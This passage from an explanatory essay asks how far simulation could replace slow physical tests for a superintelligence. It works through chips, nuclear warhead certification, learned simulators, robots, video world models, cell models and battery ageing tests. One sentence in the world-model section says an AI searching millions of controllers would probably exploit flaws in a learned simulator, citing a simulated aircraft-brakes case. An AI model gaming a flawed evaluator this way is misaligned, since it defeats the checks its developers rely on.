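Chip designers have more reason than most engineers to get a design right in simulation. At the 3-nanometre generation, a set of masks (the stencils for printing a chip's circuits) costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. If the finished chip has a fault that software can't work around, the company has to change some of the masks and manufacture the chip again, which engineers call a respin. Checking the design before manufacture takes about half of project time (Siemens EDA, *2026 Functional Verification Study*).

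Despite all this checking, very few chips go into production without a respin. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on such chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster of Siemens said the rate had historically been around 30%, then fell to 24% in the survey before the 2024 one.

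The figures should be read with some caution. Siemens sells software for checking chip designs, so it benefits if customers think the problem is getting worse. It wrote the questions for the 2024 survey and analysed the answers, while Wilson Research Group ran the survey (Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024)). The newest survey had 320 participants working on chips of this kind, so 5% is about 16 people. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design.

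Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* also warns against direct comparisons with surveys before 2024, when the company began recruiting through a sample provider instead of industry lists. But the 2024 report describes a sample from industry lists. If the later account is correct, the fall from 14.4% to 5% is too large to be due to chance, although the earlier fall to 14.4% may partly reflect the change in who answered.

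Chips can have a low rate of first-time success even when the simulations are good. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, each with an independent 99.7% chance of needing no change. The chance that the whole chip needs no change is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Most of a chip that needs a respin may work perfectly, and engineers can often use it to test everything except the faulty part. The low rate is also partly a choice. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, an executive at the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants the company's first versions to go straight into production and complains that Intel doesn't have that culture (SemiWiki).

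The faults that get through are often in places nobody checked. The Synopsys executive attributed about 70% of respins to design errors caused by changes to the specification or misunderstandings of it. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block is correct and the software starts up in hardware emulation, but the product fails once everything runs together.

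Slow simulation makes such faults harder to find. At 3,000 cycles per second, a year of simulation covers about 95 seconds of operation for a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second. A year of hardware emulation at a million cycles per second covers almost nine hours. Engineers can run many short tests in parallel, but they will probably need the real chip to find a fault that appears only after a day of continuous use.

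A respin usually delays a product by months. Intel's Ice Lake server chip first ran in December 2018 and went on sale in April 2021, after many respins (SemiAnalysis). Intel was also struggling with its manufacturing process at the time, so the respins account for only part of those 28 months.

This is probably the case where a superintelligence could improve most on people. Engineers can already prove mathematically that some parts of a chip's logic match their specification for every possible input, without simulating each one. An AI that can write millions of lines of checked proof about prime numbers may soon be able to do this for a whole processor. It could also read the specification more carefully than a tired engineer and notice when two teams have interpreted it differently.

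The survey does not yet show that effect from current AI. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants have moved beyond pilot projects in using AI to check designs, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. Without AI, the success rate might have fallen even further, since designs have also become more complicated.

A chip can fail for physical reasons even when its logic has been completely proven correct. Its voltage may dip when many circuits switch at once, or a signal may arrive slightly late because the factory made a wire thinner than intended. A mature factory has measurements from millions of earlier chips, so designers can allow for most of these problems. With an entirely new kind of transistor, they would have to collect such measurements first.

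### Nuclear warheads without nuclear tests

The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, the last on 23 September 1992. Since then, the directors of its weapons laboratories have had to judge every year whether the warheads would still work, without exploding any. Quintenz (2012), who directed the government's programme for the kind of fusion described above, said that their confidence in the warheads rests partly on computer models validated against experimental data.

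The scientists know that each basic design worked, because their predecessors exploded examples of it. They use simulation for the narrower task of predicting whether a weapon will still work after its plutonium has aged for decades and engineers have replaced some of its other parts. They measure old components, test the conventional explosives, and squeeze small amounts of plutonium in experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. They put the results into the simulations and check the programs against the records of the old tests.

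The laboratories often summarise their confidence as a ratio:

confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

The margin is how far a quantity lies above the minimum the warhead needs. In an invented example, one stage must release 100 units of energy to set off the next, and scientists expect it to release 130, with an uncertainty of 10. The margin is then 30, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3. Ageing can shrink the margin, and an unfamiliar replacement part can increase the uncertainty. If the ratio gets close to 1, the scientists can no longer be confident that the warhead will work.

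Like the safety factor for the battery's predicted life, this ratio covers only the effects that somebody has thought of. A past explosion of the same design is reassuring partly because it also included any effects that people had missed.

The predictions appear to have held up, and scientists have validated many parts of the simulation separately. But nobody has done the most direct test, which would be to explode a forty-year-old warhead and compare the result with what the full simulation predicted. The scientists' confidence could therefore be justified or somewhat too high, and there isn't enough public information to tell which.

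Nuclear weapons scientists have given up explosive tests but still have to wait for other physical ones. The National Ignition Facility was supposed to provide some of the data they need, and it reached ignition 25 years after construction began. In December 2012 the government's nuclear security agency said that the facility's failure to ignite fuel was not a problem for current understanding of the weapons. But it warned that without ignition, scientists couldn't use experiments to explore how ageing might affect fusion in some refurbished warheads, and their analyses might be less certain (*Report defines new path for NIF* (2012)).

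For a new design, both the margin and the uncertainty would have to come from simulation, because the design has never been tested in an explosion. In 2007, American officials tried to avoid this problem by choosing a replacement warhead design based on one that had already passed an explosive test. They hoped to certify it without another test. JASON reviewed the plan and concluded that certification was not yet assured. Congress then stopped funding the project for both political and technical reasons.

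A superintelligence might learn more from the old test records than people have, and it could look for effects that the current programs leave out. It would still need samples of old plutonium to find out how the metal has changed. For a warhead unlike any in the records, it might become confident in its calculations, but it could show that they were right about the whole device only by exploding one.

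A battery developer has an easier version of this problem, because testing a cell is legal and fairly cheap. If a supplier changes one additive in a cell that has already spent ten years in cars, the AI need only predict the effect of that change, and a few months of measurements may be enough. The new chemistry in the example has no such history. The AI could shorten its wait by keeping as many familiar materials as possible, such as those in the casing, separator and positive electrode, so that only a few reactions are new.

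## What simulators learned from data can and cannot replace

Another advantage of keeping familiar materials is that the AI can learn from the records of older cells. It could use them to build a learned simulator, a model trained on data to predict a system's behaviour instead of computing it from physical equations. The model might use a cell's materials, its first few months of measurements and its owner's driving habits to predict its capacity a year later. A training program compares each prediction with the record and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can predict a new cell's capacity in a fraction of a second, without computing the reactions in between.

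The training data can also come from a slow physics calculation, as when the laser-fusion team trained a network on about 30,000 simulations. This saves time only if people use the network often. If a simulation takes an hour and the network takes a millisecond, a million predictions take about 30,000 hours of computing, including the training simulations, instead of a million hours. A single prediction would take 30,000 times as much computing as running the simulation once.

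A learned simulator can also skip the tiny time steps that make atoms so slow to simulate:

state at time t + τ = f(state at time t, τ)

Here f is the trained model, and the jump τ can be millions of times longer than a physical time step. The slow simulations that supply the training data can be short and run in parallel, so the AI could use a million computers to prepare for one long prediction, which it can't do with ordinary molecular dynamics. But the short simulations have to contain the events that matter in the long one.

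A trained model has no guarantee of being accurate under conditions its data didn't cover. Some lithium-ion cells lose capacity slowly for years and then fail within months, after a point engineers call the knee. A model trained only on cells that hadn't reached the knee would probably predict that the slow decline would continue.

### Proteins, materials and weather

A laboratory may need months or years to measure the shape of one protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured shapes to predict others, and in a 2020 competition it came close to laboratory accuracy on many proteins whose shapes the organisers had kept secret. AlphaFold 3 added DNA, drugs and other molecules in 2024, and several open models now do similar work. These models are less reliable on unfamiliar problems. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found that they are much worse at placing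 a drug molecule on a protein when the arrangement is unlike those in their training data.

Proteins also move, and simulating their motion atom by atom is as slow as simulating a battery's electrolyte. According to *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025), Microsoft's BioEmu learned which shapes a protein takes, and how often, from more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation. Its developers then refined it with measurements of how stable real proteins are.

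The next version, *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026), can also predict how the shapes change over time. It simulated a protein fragment binding to its partner in steps of up to five microseconds, the longest of which cover as much time as 2.5 billion steps of ordinary molecular dynamics. The 500 runs covered about 6.5 milliseconds of simulated time each, more than three seconds in total, and the fragment bound in 78% of them.

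Nearly all the model's data on motion comes from simulations of a microsecond or less, and these runs were thousands of times longer. Gastegger and colleagues advise users to treat predictions of slow processes as hypotheses until someone validates them. When they compared the model with ordinary molecular dynamics, its estimates of how common each shape is were typically off by around one kilocalorie per mole, or a factor of about five, and for proteins it found only about half the shapes. Molecular dynamics also has errors, so the error for real proteins could be larger. The older BioEmu is still better on single proteins, probably because of the stability measurements.

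A small amount of real data can help a great deal. When Gastegger and colleagues predicted the shape of one very large protein complex, the atoms were typically about seven nanometres out of place. After they gave the model one point where two of the chains touch, the error fell to half a nanometre. But a wrong starting structure can spoil BioEmu's predictions of how a protein moves, as *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) notes for the immune protein pro-IL-18.

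Drug developers can use these models to decide which molecules to make, but they still have to make the molecules, measure whether they bind, and test them in animals and people. The trials in people take years.

The learned force models for materials described earlier get most of their training data from calculations. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional theory calculations that took about six billion processor-hours. It includes battery electrolytes, and producing the data required no physical samples.

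Such models sometimes work well outside their training data. In 2023 Ilyes Batatia and colleagues trained a model, MACE-MP-0, only on crystals, and it could also simulate liquids such as water. But Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three widely used models, including MACE-MP-0, consistently underestimated forces and energy barriers, because their training data mostly described atoms near their resting positions. In the battery, this kind of error would make side reactions look too fast. The error was regular enough for a few extra calculations to correct much of it, and an AI could do those without a laboratory. Its results would still contain any errors in density functional theory itself.

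Materials scientists also have to make the materials that models predict, and a prediction that a crystal is stable doesn't include a method for making it. When Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that a learned model had found 380,000 new crystals likely to be stable, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the model's predicted structures.

Weather forecasters already rely on learned simulators every day. GraphCast learned from 39 years of global weather data, which scientists had reconstructed by fitting a physics model to observations. It forecasts ten days of weather in under a minute, more than 14,000 times faster than real time. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics model. Chaos still prevents either learned model from forecasting the weather on a particular day months ahead.

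In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed every hurricane of category 3 or above from the training data of FourCastNet, a weather model, to test whether it could forecast storms stronger than any it had learned from. It failed on category 5 hurricanes, forecasting them as too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. This suggests that a model trained on older battery cells could predict how a new cell ages if an older cell aged in the same way, even one with a different design, but might fail if no earlier cell did.

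Unlike battery developers, forecasters can also check each forecast within days, using measurements they need anyway as the starting point for the next one.

### Robots that practise in simulation

Robotics is the best evidence that simulation can replace physical trials. Most robotics simulators compute motion from equations, and the part that learns is the controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The controller starts with roughly random movements. Each time the simulated robot moves forward without falling, the training program makes the movements that led to this more likely.

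*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviews 232 works on how robots reuse what they have learned. In one of these works, from 2022, thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The learned controllers then worked on the real robot. Learning the same way on a single real robot would have taken far longer and caused many falls.

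A controller that works in simulation often performs worse on hardware, a drop engineers call the sim-to-real gap. According to *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), even an initial drop in performance can make a humanoid fall or break.

The standard remedy is domain randomisation. If engineers don't know how slippery the floor will be, they can give each simulated robot a different floor, so that the controller has to learn movements that work on all of them and the real floor is one more variation. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) varied the friction of the ground, the humanoid's mass and balance, the strength of its motors, and the delay before they respond. The method also works for cameras. He and Xu describe a 2017 vision system that trained only on artificial images with random textures and lighting, and could locate real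 objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

A controller trained with randomisation to cope with both ice and carpet may walk too cautiously on either. *FADA* (2026) notes that broad randomisation often makes humanoid controllers overly conservative. Randomisation also can't supply an effect that the simulator leaves out. In a 2018 experiment that He and Xu discuss, randomisation alone wasn't enough to make a real four-legged robot walk, and the engineers first had to model its motors better.

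Engineers can also correct the simulator with real data. In 2019 one group replaced the simulator's equations for the motors of the robot ANYmal with a network trained on measurements from the real motors. With controllers trained in the corrected simulator, the real robot could walk and get up after a fall. ASAP, a 2025 system, applies the same idea to a whole humanoid. Engineers record how the real robot moves, train a model of the difference between the recording and the simulation, and retrain the controller with that difference included. A racing drone that beat human world champions in 2023 also relied on a simulator corrected with data from real flights.

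Some controllers adapt while they run. One controller for a small four-legged robot uses the robot's recent movements to estimate conditions such as the load on its back, and adjusts within a fraction of a second.

The remaining gap varies a lot by task. The figures below all come from He and Xu, but they involve different robots and scoring methods, so they aren't a ranking.

| Task on the real robot | Success after training in simulation | For comparison |
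|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects (2019) | 70% | 91% after another 5,000 real grasps |
| Handling objects in scenes rebuilt from photographs (2025) | 86% | 97.5% for controllers trained on real data |
| The easiest of several cloth tasks (2018) | About 90% | – |
| Hanging up a cloth (2018) | About 47% | – |
| Folding a cloth diagonally (2018) | About 40% | – |

In the grasping experiment, the robot did about as well with 5,000 real grasps as an earlier system that had needed 580,000, so simulation replaced more than 99% of the real attempts. The 86% success rate in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because it means more than five times as many failures as a rate of 97.5%.

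Cloth is hard to simulate because it can take an enormous number of shapes, and its stiffness and friction can't be seen or looked up in a database. Wider randomisation helped least, according to He and Xu. Researchers got better results by having the robot learn something simpler in simulation, such as which points on two pictures of a fabric correspond, or a single flinging movement that it could refine on real cloth. Touch is hard to simulate for a similar reason, because the forces depend on tiny surface details that robot simulators don't contain. These failures show that success with rigid legs on firm ground is weak evidence that simulation will work for soft materials. Simulating cloth may still be possible, since an AI could measure the cloth or write a better contact model.

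The evidence on transfer from simulation to reality also has gaps. He and Xu graded 43 claims about it and judged that 34 came from well-controlled comparisons, but only three of those 34 also reported how much the results varied between trials. They found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims they graded on all kinds of transfer.

A robot can learn a physical skill quickly even without an ordinary simulator. *World Models* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in about an hour using only its own sensor data. The robot's software trained a model of how its body responds to commands, and the controller practised inside that model between real steps. An hour of real movement was enough because every second of walking produced data on how the legs respond.

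These results support forecasts of rapid progress in robotics, but they don't easily apply to the battery. A walking robot can detect that it is tipping and move a foot, so its controller can compensate for many of the simulator's errors as they happen. A battery's management system can limit charging, but it can't undo a side reaction. The robot trials also lasted only seconds or minutes, and a simulation that teaches a humanoid to walk doesn't show whether its gearboxes will last ten years.

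### World models made from video

Much robot work now involves objects that nobody has described in equations, such as a banana in a cluttered kitchen. Video world models learn from recordings, rather than equations, to predict what a camera will see next, given what it sees now and what the robot does. One, V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. He and Xu report that it could plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training recordings.

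Robot developers increasingly use such models to test controllers. The controller sends its commands to the world model instead of a robot, and a person or another AI watches the video the model generates and decides whether the task succeeded. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tried this with six controllers, each on the same 90 tasks it had attempted in reality. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only six controllers, a standard calculation puts the true correlation between about 0.85 and nearly 1. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, based on 20 real trials of each controller.

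Predicted success rates can also correlate well with real ones and still be far off. Suppose three controllers really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and the world model predicts 50%, 65% and 80%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the worst controller looks more than twice as good as it is. Such overestimates seem to be common. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that world models often show a robot completing a task after its gripper has missed the object. Further training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but that error was measured against an ordinary simulator, not real robots.

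Developers who only want to know which controller is better can tolerate some of this optimism. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds the predictions useful for ranking controllers even when the success rates are wrong. But some of the models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked two well-known controllers in the wrong order when the models ran at a fast, rough setting. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model that ranks familiar controllers correctly may misjudge one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. A superintelligence searching through millions of controllers would probably find such flaws, as happened with the simulated aircraft brakes.

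Self-driving cars have the most to gain from learned simulators, because dangerous events on the road are so rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about twelve years. A world model can replay a recorded journey thousands of times with a cyclist in a different place each time. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* lists testing among the uses of GAIA-3, a world model for driving. It also describes a hybrid called OmniDreams, which generates what the car's sensors would detect while a conventional simulator handles the traffic and physics.

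The hybrid seems sensible, since a developer can check the laws of motion separately from the pictures. But a fleet's recordings contain few serious crashes, so the world model has the least data on the events its users most need it to predict. Developers can collect some of that data by crashing real cars on a test track, but they still have to find out from real roads how often each kind of danger occurs.

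### Predicting how a cell responds

Cell biology has been much harder. Biologists can switch a gene off or make it more active and measure what happens to thousands of others. A model that predicted the results accurately could replace many of these experiments and help find drug targets.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models, five of them pretrained on data from large numbers of cells. In one experiment, the models learned from 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs, then predicted the effects of 62 new pairs. Every model did worse than adding together the separate effects of the two genes. For single genes that the models had no data on, none consistently beat predicting the average effect in the training data for every gene.

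The best method was a simple linear model trained on gene changes in a different type of cell. Recordings of undisturbed cells helped very little. This makes sense because such recordings contain little information about how cells respond to interference.

*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) explains some of the failure by examining GEARS, one of the models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had tested. GEARS's predictions of gene activity had a correlation of 0.977 with the measurements, but a model can score high by predicting no change, because most genes hardly respond when another is switched off. For the changes themselves, the correlation was only 0.076, while using the average change from the training data as the prediction for every gene gave 0.267.

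Gao then retrained GEARS to predict the changes. The correlation rose to 0.179, and to about 0.22 in versions with further adjustments, still below the simple average's score. The version that scored 0.179 predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of genes, against 57% for the average. Gao also reports that the model transferred well to a second type of cell. That is doubtful, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describe the same data as coming from K562 cells, the type that Gao's model had trained on. The model may only have transferred from one experiment to another.

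Experts still disagree about how good the models are because the results depend so much on the choice of measure. *VCBench* (2026) notes that simple methods can match complex ones in some settings, while measures that focus on each gene's particular effect can favour deep learning. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* treats the question as open.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual competition on this problem. More than 1,200 teams submitted results in 2025, and Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that the models didn't yet consistently outperform simpler methods. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task, in which teams had to predict how switching off genes would affect six types of cell, using only measurements of undisturbed cells of those types. The organisers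 supplied no training set.

On the 2026 scale, predicting the average response scores 0, and repeating the real experiment scores 1. The median team scored 0.071. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents work on the task for 34 days, with short instructions from people. The agents scored 0.234 and came 123rd of 1,458 teams. On the final cells, which nobody could practise on, they scored 0.22. So models can now do better than predicting the average response, even for unfamiliar cells, but this entry closed less than a quarter of the gap between that baseline and repeating the experiment.

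### How much real data a superintelligence would need

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated Cotra about robots, thinks the need for data undermines the idea of a superintelligence that learns mainly by simulation. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, he objects to treating the world as a giant chess game. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules are a perfect simulation of chess, but nobody has such rules for a battery factory or a cell. In a follow-up, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he argues that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation", so simulation can't replace data gathering.

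A reader who disagreed with Lee argued in a comment on Understanding AI that a superintelligence would run simulations more efficiently and accurately than human engineers do. The reader accepted that it would still need outside data, and thought the two of them differed mainly over how much better its simulations would be. Others go further and argue that an AI could generate the data itself when scientists already know the physical laws, as they do for atoms.

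AlphaFold supports both sides. As Lee would expect, it needed protein shapes that laboratories had spent about fifty years measuring. But those measurements were public, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 far outperformed other groups' programs that had access to the same data. The data contained much more than people had extracted from it, and a superintelligence would probably find other data like this.

The force models are the clearest exception to Lee's argument, because an AI can generate as many training examples as its computers allow. It would need measurements mainly to find out where density functional theory is wrong. Walking robots need some real data, but often very little, since engineers know the laws of motion and can measure a motor in an afternoon. Lee's argument is stronger for cloth and touch. Video doesn't record forces, so even a great deal of it may not show how hard a hand is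 squeezing.

The cell competition is a more direct test of the reply, because AIs had a month to get what they could out of public data. The agents roughly doubled their score, from 0.104 to 0.217, before they added the datasets that led to their next big improvement, so better use of existing data helped a lot. But progress then slowed, and Wang and colleagues estimate from the trend that spending twice as much would have raised the final score only to about 0.27. A superintelligence might well do much better than these agents, and a few dozen teams already had. We can't tell from the experiment whether the public data contains enough information for a score close to 1.

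The agents also needed a way to judge their own ideas, since they could submit only two entries a day for official scoring. They built a substitute test from public data. The first version predicted the official scores poorly, with a correlation of 0.24. The agents eventually raised the correlation to 0.88 by working out why the two sets of scores disagreed. A learned simulator for batteries would probably need to be corrected against physical tests in the same way, but those take months or years, while the agents got their official scores the same day.

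There is a similar dispute over whether AIs could quickly learn to do most jobs. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that learning from fewer examples doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist, and that AIs would have to collect it by working in the real world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) found no bottlenecks strong enough to stop AI progress from accelerating, though it predicts that they will slow progress. The two disagree less than they seem to, at least for testing a product, because missing data would barely delay a fast AI if it took an hour to collect but would set the schedule if it took ten years.

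An AI simulating the battery could calculate reaction rates with a learned force model. It could also learn from charging records from millions of cars, if carmakers are willing to share them. These records would help most with the casing, the separator and the other parts that the new cell shares with old ones. But if the new electrolyte starts a reaction that nobody thought to calculate and that leaves no trace in the first six months, a learned simulator has no data to learn it from. The AI would then need a physical test that makes the reaction detectable sooner.

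## Getting by with fewer, faster or parallel physical tests

Forecasts of fast progress don't rest on simulation alone. Someone who accepts that a new battery needs physical tests can still argue that a superintelligence would need fewer of them than people do, or would find quicker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence.

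They begin by conceding that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare technological development to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour spent in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no car could make it shorter than an hour.

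Yudkowsky and Soares then suggest ways to shorten that last hour. The AI might realise that old data already contain the answer. It might think of a faster test that is about as reliable, or run many quick and unreliable ones in parallel. It might combine several tests in one complicated experiment, since it could untangle the results with little effort. It might build quicker apparatus, such as a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering them one by one. Or it might skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

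### Speeding up the battery's ageing test

Engineers usually speed up an ageing test by heating the cell. The gain depends on the energy barrier of the reaction:

speed-up = e^((barrier ÷ k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

Here T₁ and T₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvins, and k is 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. Raising the temperature from 25 °C to 60 °C makes a reaction with a barrier of half an electronvolt about 7.7 times faster, so ten years of the reaction fit into less than sixteen months. With a barrier of one electronvolt, the reaction runs 60 times faster and ten years fit into two months.

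A real cell has several reactions with different barriers. By the time one has gone through ten years' worth of change in the hot cell, another may have gone through 77 years' worth. If the cell fails, the engineers have to work out whether it would also have failed in a car. Heat can also hide problems. For example, metallic lithium builds up on the electrode most readily when a cell charges in the cold. An AI could test cells at many temperatures and work out each reaction's barrier separately, as engineers already try to do, but only for reactions with a measurable effect during the test.

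More precise measurement can also give an early answer. A cell that charges once a day and must keep 80% of its capacity for ten years can lose at most about 0.006% per charge. An instrument that could detect a loss that small would show within weeks whether the cell was losing capacity slowly enough. Jeff Dahn's group at Dalhousie University began building very precise chargers for this purpose around 2010. This seems the most promising shortcut for a superintelligence, because a better instrument doesn't disturb the chemistry. But such an instrument measures only the current rate of loss, so it can't reveal a reaction that starts in year six.

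Many imprecise tests can together give a precise result if their errors are independent. If a short test predicts each cell's life with a random error of 30%, the average over 100 similar cells has an error of about 3%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the tests share, such as missing a reaction that starts after they end.

Combining tests saves cells and equipment but little time. Suppose the AI wants to know how seven additives affect the electrolyte. It could make one plain batch and seven with a single additive each, then compare each of the seven with the plain one. Or it could make eight mixtures, arranged so that each additive is in half of them and each pair of additives occurs together in two. For each additive, it could then compare the four batches that contain it with the four that don't. The simpler plan would need four times as many cells to be as precise. But if two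 additives in a mixture react with each other, their combined effect can look like the effect of a third. The simpler plan also need not take longer, because the AI could test all its cells at once.

Building for every hypothesis could save the most time in this case. After a year of tests, the carmaker could start selling the batteries in cars with modules that a garage can easily replace, and pay for the replacements if the AI turns out to be wrong. Customers' driving would then serve as the ten-year test. The carmaker may well accept the financial risk of batteries losing range, but not the risk of fires.

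*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?* adds that an AI could choose, from all the possible routes to an advance, the one that requires the least experimentation. For example, a carmaker that wants more range by any means might get it from a familiar battery chemistry and a lighter car. The carmaker loses that option if the technology is defined as a specific new chemistry.

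### Relativity, the genome and space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with Einstein's theory of general relativity. They write that eight years passed before astronomers tested it on new data, by measuring how far the Sun bent starlight during the eclipse of May 1919. They think the wait didn't hold up any real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's didn't.

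Einstein finished general relativity in November 1915, so the wait was three and a half years. An eight-year wait would start in 1911, when he published an earlier estimate of how much the Sun bends starlight, which was half the correct figure. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending in 1914, but the First World War stopped the work. Einstein then found the right figure by improving his theory, before anybody had measured the bending. This is a better example of theory getting ahead of experiment than the one in the supplement.

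Einstein did have data, though. Urbain Le Verrier had identified the problem with Mercury's orbit in 1859, using records of the planet crossing the Sun that went back to 1697. Einstein needed only a few numbers, but astronomers had spent more than a century and a half collecting the observations behind them. A superintelligence could make similar use of any existing archive, but there may be none for a new electrolyte.

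If Anyone Builds It also points out that a civilisation with satellites could have used the satellites' clocks to test the theory in less than a day. In 1915 nobody had a rocket that could reach orbit or a clock accurate enough for the test. Building them would have taken far longer than waiting for the eclipse.

The GPS test satellite that engineers launched in 1977 had a correction for relativity that they could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock gained some 38 microseconds a day, within about 1% of the prediction, and switched it on. The supplement is slightly wrong to describe satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, but its point still holds. Preparing for both outcomes was easy because there were only two and the engineers could choose between them with a switch.

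The Human Genome Project is their example of people removing bottlenecks as they go. The planners expected it to take fifteen years and three billion dollars. It finished two years early, a speed-up of only 15%, and $300 million under budget. Later progress in sequencing is much better evidence for their view. In 2022 a team led from Stanford reported sequencing a patient's genome in about five hours, more than 20,000 times faster than the original project.

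Sequencing could speed up this much because the genome is already there to read, and machines can read millions of its fragments at once. A new battery's condition in year nine doesn't exist yet, so even the best instrument can't measure it.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast space probes with software. Programmers experiment constantly because mistakes are easy to fix, while engineers think much harder about a probe and fit it with instruments they can use for experiments nobody has thought of yet. This shows that people can manage with fewer trials when each one is expensive, but they still do much of the testing on the ground. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly on its first attempt in space, after years of tests on Earth. In 2018, engineers found that screws and washers had come off the sunshield cover after they exposed part of the telescope to the noise of a simulated launch.

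### Choosing between 224 ways to charge a cell

The clearest measurement of how much time better testing can save on batteries is now several years old. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, looked for a way to charge a cell to 80% in ten minutes without wearing it out quickly. They had 224 candidate protocols, which differed in how much current the cell received at each stage. Running one cell to failure took about 40 days, and their equipment held 48 cells. Testing each protocol on three cells would have taken:

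224 × 3 ÷ 48 × 40 days = 560 days

They finished in 16 days. They stopped each cell after 100 charges, or about four days, and a model predicted its full life from early changes in its voltage and capacity. After each batch, an algorithm chose the next one, favouring protocols with long or uncertain predicted lives. It estimated how long cells would last under untested protocols from the results for similar ones. The team needed four batches instead of fourteen and never tested 117 of the protocols. Stopping early made each batch ten times shorter, and choosing protocols this way cut the number of batches by a factor of 3.5, so testing was 35 times faster overall.

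Extra equipment could have provided much of the same gain. With fourteen times as many places for cells, the team could have run all 672 tests at once and finished in 40 days without prediction, but they needed prediction to finish any sooner.

The model could predict failures only because Attia and colleagues had trained it on data from 41 cells that had already reached the end of their lives. Collecting that data from scratch would have added about 40 days, for a total of 56 days, which is still ten times faster than 560 days. But if a cell takes ten years to fail, collecting the training data would take that long too.

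The team then checked nine of the protocols by running five cells on each to failure. The predicted ranking matched the observed one well, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but the predicted lifetimes were systematically off, probably because some cells had spent longer in storage than others. Ageing in storage, called calendar ageing, matters a great deal for a car that is parked most of the day.

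The tests also contradicted expert advice. Most published protocols reduce the current steadily as the cell charges, to stop metallic lithium from forming. The best protocols in the experiment kept the current nearly constant, and only ten of the top 75 followed the usual pattern. Attia and colleagues suspect that heat did more damage than metallic lithium in these cells. A simulation based on the conventional explanation might have rejected the best protocols, so even four-day tests of real cells were worth running.

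Later work has tried to rely on fewer recorded failures. *Feature-driven closed-loop optimization for battery fast charging* (2023) searches another set of 224 protocols without training a model to predict lifetime. It instead optimises a feature of the early cycles that is closely related to the end of life, but establishing that relationship still required observing cells fail.

In 2025 Jiawei Zhang, Ziyou Song and colleagues trained a system on public records of small cylindrical cells, then used it to predict the lives of large pouch cells with various designs. The typical error was about 7%, and they estimated that the method would cut testing time by 98% compared with normal industrial practice. This suggests that old records can help the carmaker even with cells of quite a different shape and size. All the cells were lithium-ion, though, so a new electrolyte would be a harder test.

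### Laboratories that run themselves

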